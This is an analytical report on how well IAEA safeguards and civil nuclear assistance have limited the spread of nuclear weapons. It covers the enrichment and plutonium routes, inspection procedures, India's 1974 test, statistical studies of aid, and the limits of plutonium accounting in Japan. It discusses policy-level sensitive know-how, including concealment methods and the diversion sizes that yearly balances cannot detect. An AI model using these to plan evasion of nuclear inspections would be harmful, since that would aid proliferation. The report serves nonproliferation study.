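# How well international nuclear safeguards and fuel-supply schemes have limited the spread of nuclear weapons

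## How nuclear inspection and fuel supply are meant to prevent weapons

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna, uses to check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Since its founding in 1957, the IAEA has also helped states use nuclear technology for electricity and medicine, and more recently it has kept a reserve of reactor fuel for members whose ordinary supply fails. Governments have expected both the safeguards and the assistance to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Judging whether they did requires knowing what inspectors look for, what they do in a normal year, and what should happen when a state's nuclear material accounts do not balance.

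### Two routes to fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to make, and the plants that handle them also have ordinary civil uses.

The uranium route to a weapon is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90%. Enrichment plants today usually use gas centrifuges to separate the lighter uranium-235 atoms from the heavier uranium-238 atoms, and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons material.

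Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. In a simplified example, if a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and loses none of the seven, it must remove 860 of the other atoms to reach 5% uranium-235. It must remove another 105 to get from 5% to 20%, and only about 27 more to get from 20% to 90%. This is why uranium at 60%, the level of Iran's most enriched stock, is only a short technical step from weapons grade, as Boston 25 News' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026) notes.

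The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, whether or not the operator intends it. While the plutonium stays in the used fuel, intense radiation makes it very hard to handle. Reprocessing removes that obstacle by chemically separating the plutonium from the used fuel. Some states reprocess to make new reactor fuel, but the separated plutonium could also be used in a bomb. An operator can also produce plutonium secretly in an inspected reactor. The IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary gives the example of putting undeclared uranium into the reactor, leaving it there until plutonium forms, and then removing it.

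A civil enrichment or reprocessing plant differs from a military one in how the operator uses the product, and no technical line separates the two.

### The agency and the bargain

*The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces the idea of safeguards to a November 1945 declaration by the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada. The leaders called for enforceable safeguards but conceded that no such system could, by itself, stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

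The IAEA grew out of President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give fissile material to an international stockpile for other states to use in civil work. Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, points out that the speech did not mention safeguards. Eisenhower saw the donations themselves as arms control, since the Soviet Union could not put the material it gave up into warheads. The United States dropped the stockpile during the negotiations, but states still expected to share materials and technology. Because recipients might misuse them, the negotiators gave the new agency a safeguards role. The agency was slow to take up this role, hiring its first inspector two years after its founding and carrying out its first inspection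 in 1962.

The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and polices its use, which is an obvious conflict of interest. In Davenport's account, Roehrlich argues that the two tasks depended on each other, because states accepted control over their use of nuclear technology in return for access to it. At first, the controls applied only to what a state received through the IAEA. A state that received a reactor this way promised not to use it for any military purpose and let inspectors check, but it could build a second reactor on its own and keep inspectors out of that one.

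The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, widened the deal. Five states that already had nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them for the time being and undertook to pursue disarmament. Every other member agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspection. In exchange, the treaty recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". The UN Security Council repeated that phrase in a 2015 resolution on Iran, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Council's wording covers research, production and use, with no exception for enrichment or reprocessing, and several members have lawfully built such plants under inspection.

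Each non-nuclear-weapon member must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" under the state's control, including material the state has failed to declare. The full procedures do not apply to uranium still in mining or ore processing, and a state may arrange to remove material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion.

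Under these agreements the IAEA tries to detect the diversion of declared material, the secret production of material at declared sites, and any nuclear work the state has hidden altogether. The original agreements gave inspectors few practical tools for finding hidden work, but the voluntary Additional Protocol has given them more since 1997.

Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from diverting its own plutonium to weapons. Analysts at the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, explain that safeguards prevent diversion only to the extent that the risk of timely detection deters it. Safeguards can also reassure neighbouring states, which have less reason to start their own weapons programmes if they trust the inspections. Both effects require governments to believe that the IAEA can detect cheating, and deterrence also requires them to expect someone to act on its findings.

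A state that wants foreign reactors, training or fuel must accept inspection to get them, and it risks losing them if it cheats. Davenport reports that negotiators in the 1970s thought the threat of losing technical cooperation, together with public exposure and referral to the Security Council, would be enough to deter states from cheating. A fuel-supply guarantee has a narrower purpose. A state that can count on buying reactor fuel has less civil reason to build an enrichment plant. The weakness of these arrangements is that civil assistance also trains people and builds industries that a weapons programme can use.

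### One inspection cycle

When a member state decides to build a plant that makes reactor fuel, it must immediately give the IAEA preliminary design information. It must later complete a detailed questionnaire on the plant's layout and the flow of material through it. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the submitted design. The agency then divides the plant into accounting areas and chooses where it will measure the material.

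Once the plant is running, the operator keeps a ledger of the nuclear material in each area, and the national authority uses it to report to the IAEA. If an area starts the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If the closing measurement finds only 109 kg, the missing kilogram is called "material unaccounted for". The difference may come from measurement error or residue in the pipes, or somebody may have taken the material. At very large plants, measurement errors alone can be big enough to cause problems.

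Inspectors use seals on containers and cameras over storage areas to keep track of nuclear material between visits. If they measured a container in March and find its seal intact in September, they do not need to do a full new measurement. Safeguards officials call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge, and it saves inspectors a lot of work. When a state switches off the cameras or sends the inspectors away, the record breaks, and the agency has to measure the material again.

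Inspectors compare the ledger with the state's reports, count items, check them with radiation detectors and take samples for laboratory analysis. These checks overlap because an operator could hide missing material in many ways. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes overstating what left the plant, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, tampering with a camera, borrowing material from another facility during the inspection, and taking so little at a time that the loss falls within the measurement error.

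Each year IAEA staff evaluate all the information they have on each state and draw a conclusion, which goes into the annual Safeguards Implementation Report. The strongest, the "broader conclusion", is that *all* nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws it only where the Additional Protocol is in force and nothing points to hidden nuclear work. For 2025 it did so for 75 states, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the agency's conclusion covers only material at selected facilities, according to its results for 2024.

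If inspectors find a violation, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states that generally meets five times a year (NTI, *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors*, 2024). Governments make the decisions from then on. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it and report the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state does not comply, the Board may suspend the agency's assistance, according to VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre. Only the Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every state.

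The last steps can take a long time. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Express Tribune (2026). About fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, it voted to send the case to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Two of the three opponents were Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely.

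### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA plans its work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more). Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, for example, contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or just over ten significant quantities.

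The second planning figure is the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal components for a bomb. The IAEA estimates this time for each kind of material and schedules inspections to make detection timely, meaning early enough for other states to react before the material is in a bomb.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to metal components |
|---|---|---|
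| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | as above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | as above | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These times assume that a cheating state has already built and tested its conversion plants and has the non-nuclear parts of the weapon ready. They leave out transport and final assembly. Even so, the times in the top rows leave very little warning. The Belfer Center analysts think timely detection will always be very difficult, if not impossible, where a state has separated plutonium or centrifuges.

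The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Adopting the lower figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, which member states have shown little willingness to fund. The advisory group that proposed numerical values for the planning goals in 1977 offered them as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

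### The present scale, and what the count of armed states can prove

On 27 October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field the year before, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. The agency had drawn conclusions for 179 states, as reported in Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Inspectors spent an average of about ten days at each site that year. About 250,000 significant quantities of material are under safeguards, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, which cited the UN's news service. Belfer Center analysts put the yearly safeguards budget at little more than 3% of the New York City police budget.

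Defenders of the system often cite a warning from President John F. Kennedy. In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, he told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. Today there are nine: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal.

The gap between Kennedy's figure and the actual count of nine nuclear-armed states is weak evidence about safeguards. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and describing what might happen without one, so his figure is a poor baseline. Five of the nine had tested a weapon by 1964, before the treaty existed, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. Only North Korea joined, broke the rules and ended up with the bomb. That single failure among so many members is hard to interpret without knowing how many of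 the others would have tried. Some had an ally's nuclear protection, others could not afford a programme, and the states that joined may largely have been those that never wanted the bomb. But the Belfer Center analysts argue that without verification, even states opposed to nuclear weapons might have felt they needed at least the option. If inspection calmed such fears, there would be no incident to record. The count of nine is therefore about as consistent with safeguards having a large effect as with their having a small one.

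Particular cases can say more, provided that one keeps detection apart from its consequences. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* draws this distinction, treating the ability to detect a violation as the inspectors' business and enforcement as that of governments. Four questions follow for each case:

1. Was diversion at declared sites detectable?
2. Were hidden sites found?
3. Did a finding bring a response?
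4. Did the state choose differently as a result?

Inspections can detect undeclared nuclear activity without stopping a country from building weapons. In North Korea, inspectors found signs of such activity almost as soon as they started work, but the country still built nuclear weapons.

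## Civil nuclear aid and India's 1974 test

### A bank for fissile material

The IAEA began as a plan for a bank of nuclear material. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the agency store material donated by the nuclear powers and allocate it for farming, medicine and electricity. He saw it as an advantage that the powers could start without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system. He also expected the knowledge behind the bomb to spread anyway, possibly to every country, so secrecy looked like a poor long-term defence.

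US negotiators had dropped the large stockpile by October 1956, when Eisenhower (1956) reminded delegates of this plan in *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute*. The IAEA's Statute still provided for a voluntary version. Members could offer as much fissile material as they chose, and either keep it at home or place it in the agency's depots. The agency could then tell a member to deliver some of this material to another member "without delay". The drafters expected real vaults, and required the agency to guard its stores against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure, and to spread them out so that no region held too much. They also specified that "staff" included guards. Article XII let the agency require states to deposit surplus fissile material from the projects it supervised. Had governments used that power, a country with an aided reactor could not have built up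 its own stock of separated plutonium.

The bank never opened, and the agency had no fuel reserve of its own until 2019. One likely reason is that, under the Statute, a member that gave material to the agency could not choose which project received it, while a government that sold directly could pick its customer and set the terms. By the autumn of 1956 the United States had already negotiated nuclear agreements with 39 countries. US officials saw direct supply as a source of influence. The political scientist Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), quotes a 1957 National Security Council report predicting that American pre-eminence in civil nuclear technology would help win acceptance of safeguards. Miller adds that the Soviet Union used fuel supplies to keep control over its clients' programmes.

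Buyers had their own reason to avoid the agency, since a direct deal might come with weaker checks.

### The reactor at Trombay

In 1956 Canada agreed to help India build a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. Heavy water slows the neutrons in a reactor while absorbing very few of them, so the reactor can run on natural uranium. India could make that fuel itself instead of buying enriched uranium. Reactors of this type are also among the best for making weapons plutonium. The Trombay reactor started up in 1960 under the name CIRUS, which stood for Canada, India and the United States.

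India promised both suppliers that it would use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. IAEA inspectors never checked whether it kept that promise, because the deal predated the agency. Since India stayed out of the NPT, it also never had to open all its facilities to inspection. In the mid-1960s it began separating plutonium from CIRUS fuel at a reprocessing plant on the same site. According to Miller, India used its nuclear energy programme to justify plants of this kind.

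On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with CIRUS plutonium under the Rajasthan desert. The government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its pledge of peaceful use. This claim was more plausible then than it sounds today, because engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union had tried using nuclear explosions for excavation, and the NPT has an article on sharing the benefits of such explosions. But a device that can be used for excavation can also be used as a weapon, and Canada and the United States had warned India that they would regard any explosion as a breach. The original pledge did not define "peaceful", and nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement.

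India's case therefore provides little evidence about whether inspectors can detect diversion, because there were no inspectors at CIRUS. The site was not hidden, and Miller reports that US intelligence generally judged India's progress correctly or overestimated it. But the suppliers had no right to inspect and no agreed penalty.

### What the suppliers changed

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the test and ended it in 1976. The United States responded more mildly, imposing sanctions in the late 1970s and then waiving them when other foreign-policy aims took priority.

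The larger response was aimed at future buyers. In 1975 the main nuclear exporters began meeting in London, and these meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, called for IAEA safeguards on exports and a commitment from the buyer to peaceful use. Buyers also had to rule out nuclear explosives of any kind, so they could not argue, as India had, that a nuclear explosion could be a peaceful use.

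The guidelines still let a buyer keep its other reactors closed to inspectors. In 1978, the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities as a condition of its exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992 but exempted India from it in 2008.

Governments also became more careful about enrichment and reprocessing plants. During the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought such technology from abroad, saying it was for their energy programmes. The United States objected each time and, in Miller's account, always succeeded at least partly, either stopping the export or getting tighter safeguards. In 1977 the IAEA also stopped helping states with enrichment and reprocessing, though it continued to help with other parts of the fuel cycle, such as finding uranium and making reactor fuel.

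The finding slowly led to a response that made it harder for other countries to do what India had done. The response did not make India give up its own capability, and in 1998 India conducted more tests, which it openly described as weapons tests.

### Does IAEA aid lead to weapons programmes?

India got its reactor from two governments. One case is not enough to establish whether civil aid generally spreads weapons. The IAEA also provides aid through its technical cooperation programme, which trains scientists, sends experts and supplies equipment, and is the most widely available source of nuclear assistance.

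Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, used data on these projects since 1972 to examine whether aid is associated with decisions to seek nuclear weapons. They expected some kinds of aid to make a weapons programme cheaper and therefore more likely. They found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and that the difference was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

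Weapons programmes are rare, so even after a large relative increase in the risk, an official deciding whether to approve one more training course would be right to think that the recipient will probably never seek a weapon. Across many recipients and several decades, though, such an increase could add a few weapons programmes.

It is harder to show that the aid is the cause. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle training, so the decision to seek a bomb may have led to the aid. A causal claim would require at least evidence that the aid came before that decision.

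Pakistan and North Korea show why it matters whether aid came before a weapons programme began. Pakistan launched its weapons effort in January 1972, at the start of the period that Brown and Kaplow studied. Any IAEA aid it received after that may have helped the programme but cannot explain why Pakistan began it. North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and started building its secret plutonium reactor in 1980, so aid could have come first. Even where aid did come first, it may not have prompted the programme, because a government may privately want weapons for years before it takes a step that researchers can date.

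Studies of nuclear aid between governments also disagree about whether it spreads weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that states with more civil nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue weapons. Matthew Kroenig blamed only transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, points out that Philipp Bleek's models supported neither finding. Some of Bleek's models linked civil aid to a lower chance of acquiring weapons, but Bleek did not believe this result and suspected that a missing variable had produced it.

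### Power reactors

Miller instead asked whether countries that generate nuclear electricity, or are building reactors to do so, are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. There are good reasons to expect this, since such countries have trained engineers, reactors that produce plutonium, and a plausible excuse for buying enrichment or reprocessing plants.

The raw figures for 1954 to 2000 depend on whether one counts reactors under construction. In the table below, a country-year is one country in one year. The number of programmes in each row is calculated from Miller's percentages.

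| Country's situation that year | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

The last two rows look unfavorable to nuclear energy, but the table covers only 15 decisions, four of them in the last row. One of those four is Iran's, and Iran had suspended work on its power reactor when it began seeking weapons. Without Iran, the link is no longer close to statistical significance.

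Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes weapons easier to build with or without an energy programme. To allow for this, Miller ran nine models, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of controls. The fullest set covered wealth, industry, alliances, rivalries, trade and type of government. Energy programmes were associated with lower odds of seeking weapons in seven of the nine models, but none of the nine effects was statistically significant.

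Energy programmes may still have an effect, even though the estimates are not distinguishable from zero. In one of the nine models, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40% higher in countries with energy programmes, and 15 cases are too few to rule out an effect of that size. Miller accepts that the tests have limited power, but notes that industrial capacity multiplied the odds about sevenfold in the same model. If energy programmes have an effect, it is probably much smaller than that of industrial capacity.

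Nuclear energy programmes did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Of the 17 weapons programmes that Miller examined from 1954 on, four of the nine in countries with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight in countries without one. This comparison is also sensitive to how a single country is classified. If North Korea, which briefly had power reactors under construction, is counted as having an energy programme, the success rates become 50% with one and 29% without.

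Miller's explanation is that energy programmes attract attention and create dependence. In 60 declassified US intelligence assessments of states seeking weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15% of the time when the country had an energy programme and 52% when it did not. They were not much more accurate overall about countries with energy programmes, because most of their errors there were overestimates. This may be good enough for deterrence, since a suspicious government can apply pressure even when its estimates are wrong. States seeking weapons faced US sanctions in 29% of the years in which they had an energy programme and 9% of the years in which they did not.

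Taiwan shows this dependence most clearly. It began a weapons programme and soon afterwards started building power reactors that ran on American fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss US demands about their nuclear work, most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and Canada also refused to supply it with power reactors unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both countries abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Fuel was only part of the pressure, because both also relied on the United States for their defence, and Washington threatened that too.

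### Yugoslavia's departing scientists

Yugoslavia received about as much civil nuclear help as any developing country could hope for, and its president, Josip Broz Tito, wanted the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for its favour, and between them they supplied research reactors and equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium. Norway trained Yugoslav staff in reprocessing. In 1966 Yugoslav scientists separated their first small quantities of plutonium. A few weeks after India's test in 1974, Tito ordered the development of a nuclear weapon, although Yugoslavia had joined the NPT.

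The project failed. Hymans argues that foreign aid was one reason, because it gave the best scientists a way to leave. Those who trained in the West built reputations and contacts there, and many of the most talented stayed. Working on a secret bomb would have meant giving up publishing and the respect of foreign colleagues. By 1961 six of the seven men who had led the country's three nuclear institutes in their first decade had resigned, and four had emigrated. Two senior figures in the programme later ran safeguards at the IAEA. In 1968 a visiting French delegation found a fifth of the main institute's scientific staff working abroad.

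Foreign contacts also protected people who stayed and objected. Ivan Supek, who directed the Zagreb institute, used his international reputation to make himself hard to remove while he campaigned against the regime's nuclear plans. The scientists who heard Tito's order in 1974 took it for a fantasy or a bluff. One of them, Ivo Slaus, outwardly went along with it but left within a month for a research post at a US Navy laboratory.

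How much of this was due to aid is unclear. Hymans blames the failure mainly on bad management. Yugoslavia also opened its borders around 1965 and halved the nuclear budget in 1966, and either change would have sent scientists abroad. The case for blaming aid is stronger for the 1950s, when the state tightly restricted emigration and a foreign fellowship was one of the few ways to leave. Even then, most of those who trained abroad came home. Still, Yugoslavia's experience casts serious doubt on measuring a country's bomb-making capacity by adding up the equipment it has received.

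### Why the findings can all be true

Brown and Kaplow counted training and technical projects, while Miller counted power reactors. Iraq, Libya and Syria all sought weapons without a power reactor, so Miller's measure would not include any civil help they received. Miller suggests that the restraints on large energy programmes are stronger. Losing IAEA aid does a government little harm, whereas losing the fuel for its power stations could damage the whole economy. A small fuel-cycle project may therefore teach useful skills without giving outsiders much leverage.

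Brown and Kaplow's result is also about starting a weapons programme, whereas Hymans's argument is about being able to complete one. Aid could encourage more governments to try while leaving some of them with fewer of the scientists they need. India was well placed to avoid that shortage because, in Hymans's view, it had enough scientists to absorb the losses and a capable civil service to manage those who stayed. He thinks Yugoslavia was probably the more typical developing country, but one case study cannot establish that.

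Fuel-cycle aid probably makes weapons programmes somewhat more likely, though part of the association may arise because some governments sought aid after deciding to pursue weapons. The evidence that nuclear power itself spreads weapons is weak.

The terms of supply seem to matter at least as much as the amount. Taiwan and South Korea needed foreign fuel year after year, so their suppliers could threaten to stop. In India's case, Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water long before 1974, and India made the fuel itself. Canada withdrew its help from India's power reactors after the test, but India already had the plutonium.

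## Japan's plutonium plants and the limits of measurement

In Japan, inspectors have access to every declared plant that handles plutonium, whereas India's suppliers had no right to check what India did with the plutonium from CIRUS. All of Japan's nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards, and the Additional Protocol is in force. In June 2026, the agency concluded that all of this material had remained in peaceful use during 2025.

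Inspectors have a large amount of plutonium to monitor. At the end of 2025, Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes that reprocessing plants had separated from used fuel, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) from Japan's Cabinet Office. About 34.5 tonnes was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed fuel for Japanese utilities. The 9.9 tonnes in Japan equalled more than 1,200 significant quantities, the IAEA's unit for roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

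Japanese operators have sometimes refused intrusive checks on commercial grounds. But the IAEA has never accused Japan of refusing checks to divert plutonium, as Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) acknowledge in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, a paper otherwise very critical of safeguards. Problems with Japan's accounts therefore mostly reflect the difficulty of measuring plutonium.

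### The material balance

Material unaccounted for, the gap between a plant's books and its measured stock, comes from a material balance, which counts waste and radioactive decay as removals:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − measured closing stock

In 2025 the measured stock of plutonium at Japan's reprocessing plants was 3.2 kg lower than the recorded amount. At its fuel fabrication plants, which turn plutonium into reactor fuel, the measured stock was 0.5 kg higher. Theft can't cause a surplus, so a surplus like this has to come from errors in measurement or record-keeping, and errors of the same size could also hide a real loss.

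Both discrepancies were small partly because the plants were nearly idle. Japan separated no plutonium in 2025 and used none to make fuel. Measurement errors grow with the amount of material a plant processes.

### Why 246 kg could be missing

Kuperman and colleagues consider a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of used fuel is plutonium, so between seven and eight tonnes of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. If the measurements have an uncertainty of 1%, the yearly plutonium balance has a standard error of about 75 kg. Even with no plutonium missing, the balance would be off by more than 75 kg in about one year out of three.

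Inspectors must decide how large a shortfall should trigger an alarm. The IAEA's advisory group recommended a false-alarm rate below 5% and at least a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone produces a shortfall of more than 1.645 standard errors in 5% of cases, so the alarm level is about 123 kg. A true loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above that level to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The detection threshold is therefore 3.29 standard errors, or about 246 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities.

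The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for smaller losses:

| Plutonium missing over the year | Significant quantities | Chance that the yearly balance triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 28% |
| 123 kg | about 15 | 50% |
| 246 kg | about 31 | 95% |

On its own, the yearly balance is almost useless for detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium, because an alarm is nearly as likely when nothing is missing. If inspectors lowered the alarm threshold enough to catch an 8 kg loss 95% of the time, they would get a false alarm in about 94% of the years when nothing was missing. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who face too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

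Better instruments help only a little. Shirley Johnson, who led the IAEA's safeguards project at Japan's large new reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, considered a measurement uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8%, which would still leave a detection threshold of roughly 170 to 200 kg of plutonium. Lowering the threshold to 8 kg would require an uncertainty of about 0.03%.

### Shortfalls at real plants

The largest dispute in Japan concerned a fuel fabrication plant at Tokai, which opened in 1988. Plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which staff handled it. By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. The operator had worked with the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States to develop a way to measure the residue without opening the boxes, but the overall uncertainty was about 15%. Even if all 69 kg was residue, that uncertainty amounted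 to about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity.

The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the residue directly. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that the discrepancy was below 10 kg. That was still not below 8 kg, and the work had taken more than two years, whereas the IAEA aims to detect a sudden diversion of such material within one month.

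The older reprocessing plant at Tokai slowly built up a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that since 1977 the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than the arriving fuel should have contained. This was nearly 3% of the plutonium the plant had handled, and averaged about one significant quantity a year. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding, which left 59 kg unexplained. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. Nobody had directly measured the plutonium in the arriving fuel, so that amount was an estimate too.

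Plants in Britain and France had similar trouble under Euratom, the European inspectorate, which has the same one-month goal. The cases below are all from Kuperman and colleagues.

| Plant | Discrepancy in plutonium | How long it lasted | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai fuel plant, Japan | 69 kg by 1994 | More than two years after it became public | Residue in gloveboxes; below 10 kg after the clean-out |
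| Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan | 206 kg by 2003 | Built up over about 25 years | 147 kg attributed to waste, cladding and decay |
| Sellafield reprocessing plant, Britain | 190 kg | About eight months before the accounts showed a problem | Leak from a broken pipe inside the plant |
| Sellafield fuel plant, Britain | 29.6 kg in a 2005 audit | Not given | Operator denied any unauthorised removal |
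| Cadarache fuel plant, France | 8 kg expected at closure in 2004, up to 39 kg projected in 2009 | Five years | Residue in gloveboxes |

The Sellafield leak is the most useful of these cases because the loss was real and investigators later established its size. The accounts revealed it before the safety detectors, several of which were broken. But by then 190 kg of plutonium had escaped from the pipe, and staff took another month to find the leak. A state that had secretly removed the same solution would have had plenty of time to make weapons from it.

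These cases show that an innocent explanation can take years to confirm, and inspectors cannot rule out a diversion in the meantime. None of the cases shows that anyone diverted plutonium.

### Counting fuel at reactors

Accounting is much easier at a reactor. In 2025 Japan imported 1,283 kg of plutonium from France in fresh fuel for the Takahama power station. The shipment consisted of 32 assemblies, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan*. Each contained about 40 kg of plutonium, or five significant quantities.

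An inspector can count 32 fuel assemblies and check their serial numbers. If one is missing, measurement error cannot be the reason. Japan's plutonium accounts include a line for material unaccounted for at reprocessing and fuel plants, but not at reactors.

Inspectors also use seals and radiation detectors when they count fuel assemblies, because a dummy could be counted as a real one. Counting works only while the assemblies are intact. A reprocessing plant chops them up and dissolves them in acid, and from then on inspectors have to measure liquids and powders.

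### More frequent balances, cameras and seals

One remedy is to calculate the plutonium balance more often. If the example plant did this every week, only about 150 kg of plutonium would pass through between balances. An uncertainty of 1% would then be 1.5 kg, and the detection threshold for that week would be about 5 kg, ignoring errors in measuring the stock inside the plant. In an influential 1990 paper on safeguards at such plants, Marvin Miller of MIT similarly found that weekly inventories could detect the sudden removal of one significant quantity.

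Weekly checks are less effective against slow theft. Someone who took 8 kg of plutonium over a year would remove only about 160 grams a week, far less than the weekly measurement error. Inspectors can add up many weeks of results to look for a trend, and random errors then partly cancel out. Errors from a badly calibrated instrument are harder to deal with because they are the same every week.

Stopping a large plant every week is also impractical, since cleaning it out and measuring everything takes about a week. Operators therefore have to estimate the material in pipes and tanks while the plant runs. At Rokkasho, tests of one system for making these estimates found an uncertainty of 6%, even for fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium. At Sellafield, the operator and Euratom announced in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational". After the leak, the operator conceded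 that its accounting system was not designed to track material in anything like real time.

Cameras and seals do not depend on measuring plutonium. A camera can record used fuel moving from the storage pool to the cell where machines cut it up, and a seal on a tank of plutonium solution can show that someone has opened the tank. Inspectors who stay at the plant can check these devices and compare the operator's records with what they see. A thief would have to evade these checks as well as the yearly balance. But a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks for cameras and seals to cover them all.

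Since 1995 IAEA inspectors have also wiped surfaces at enrichment plants and analysed the particles they collect, which can reveal highly enriched uranium in a plant that should make only reactor fuel. Miller called this a significant deterrent in a later assessment, which Thomas Cochran quoted in a paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. Swabs are less useful at reprocessing plants because inspectors expect to find separated plutonium there.

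### Does the layered approach work?

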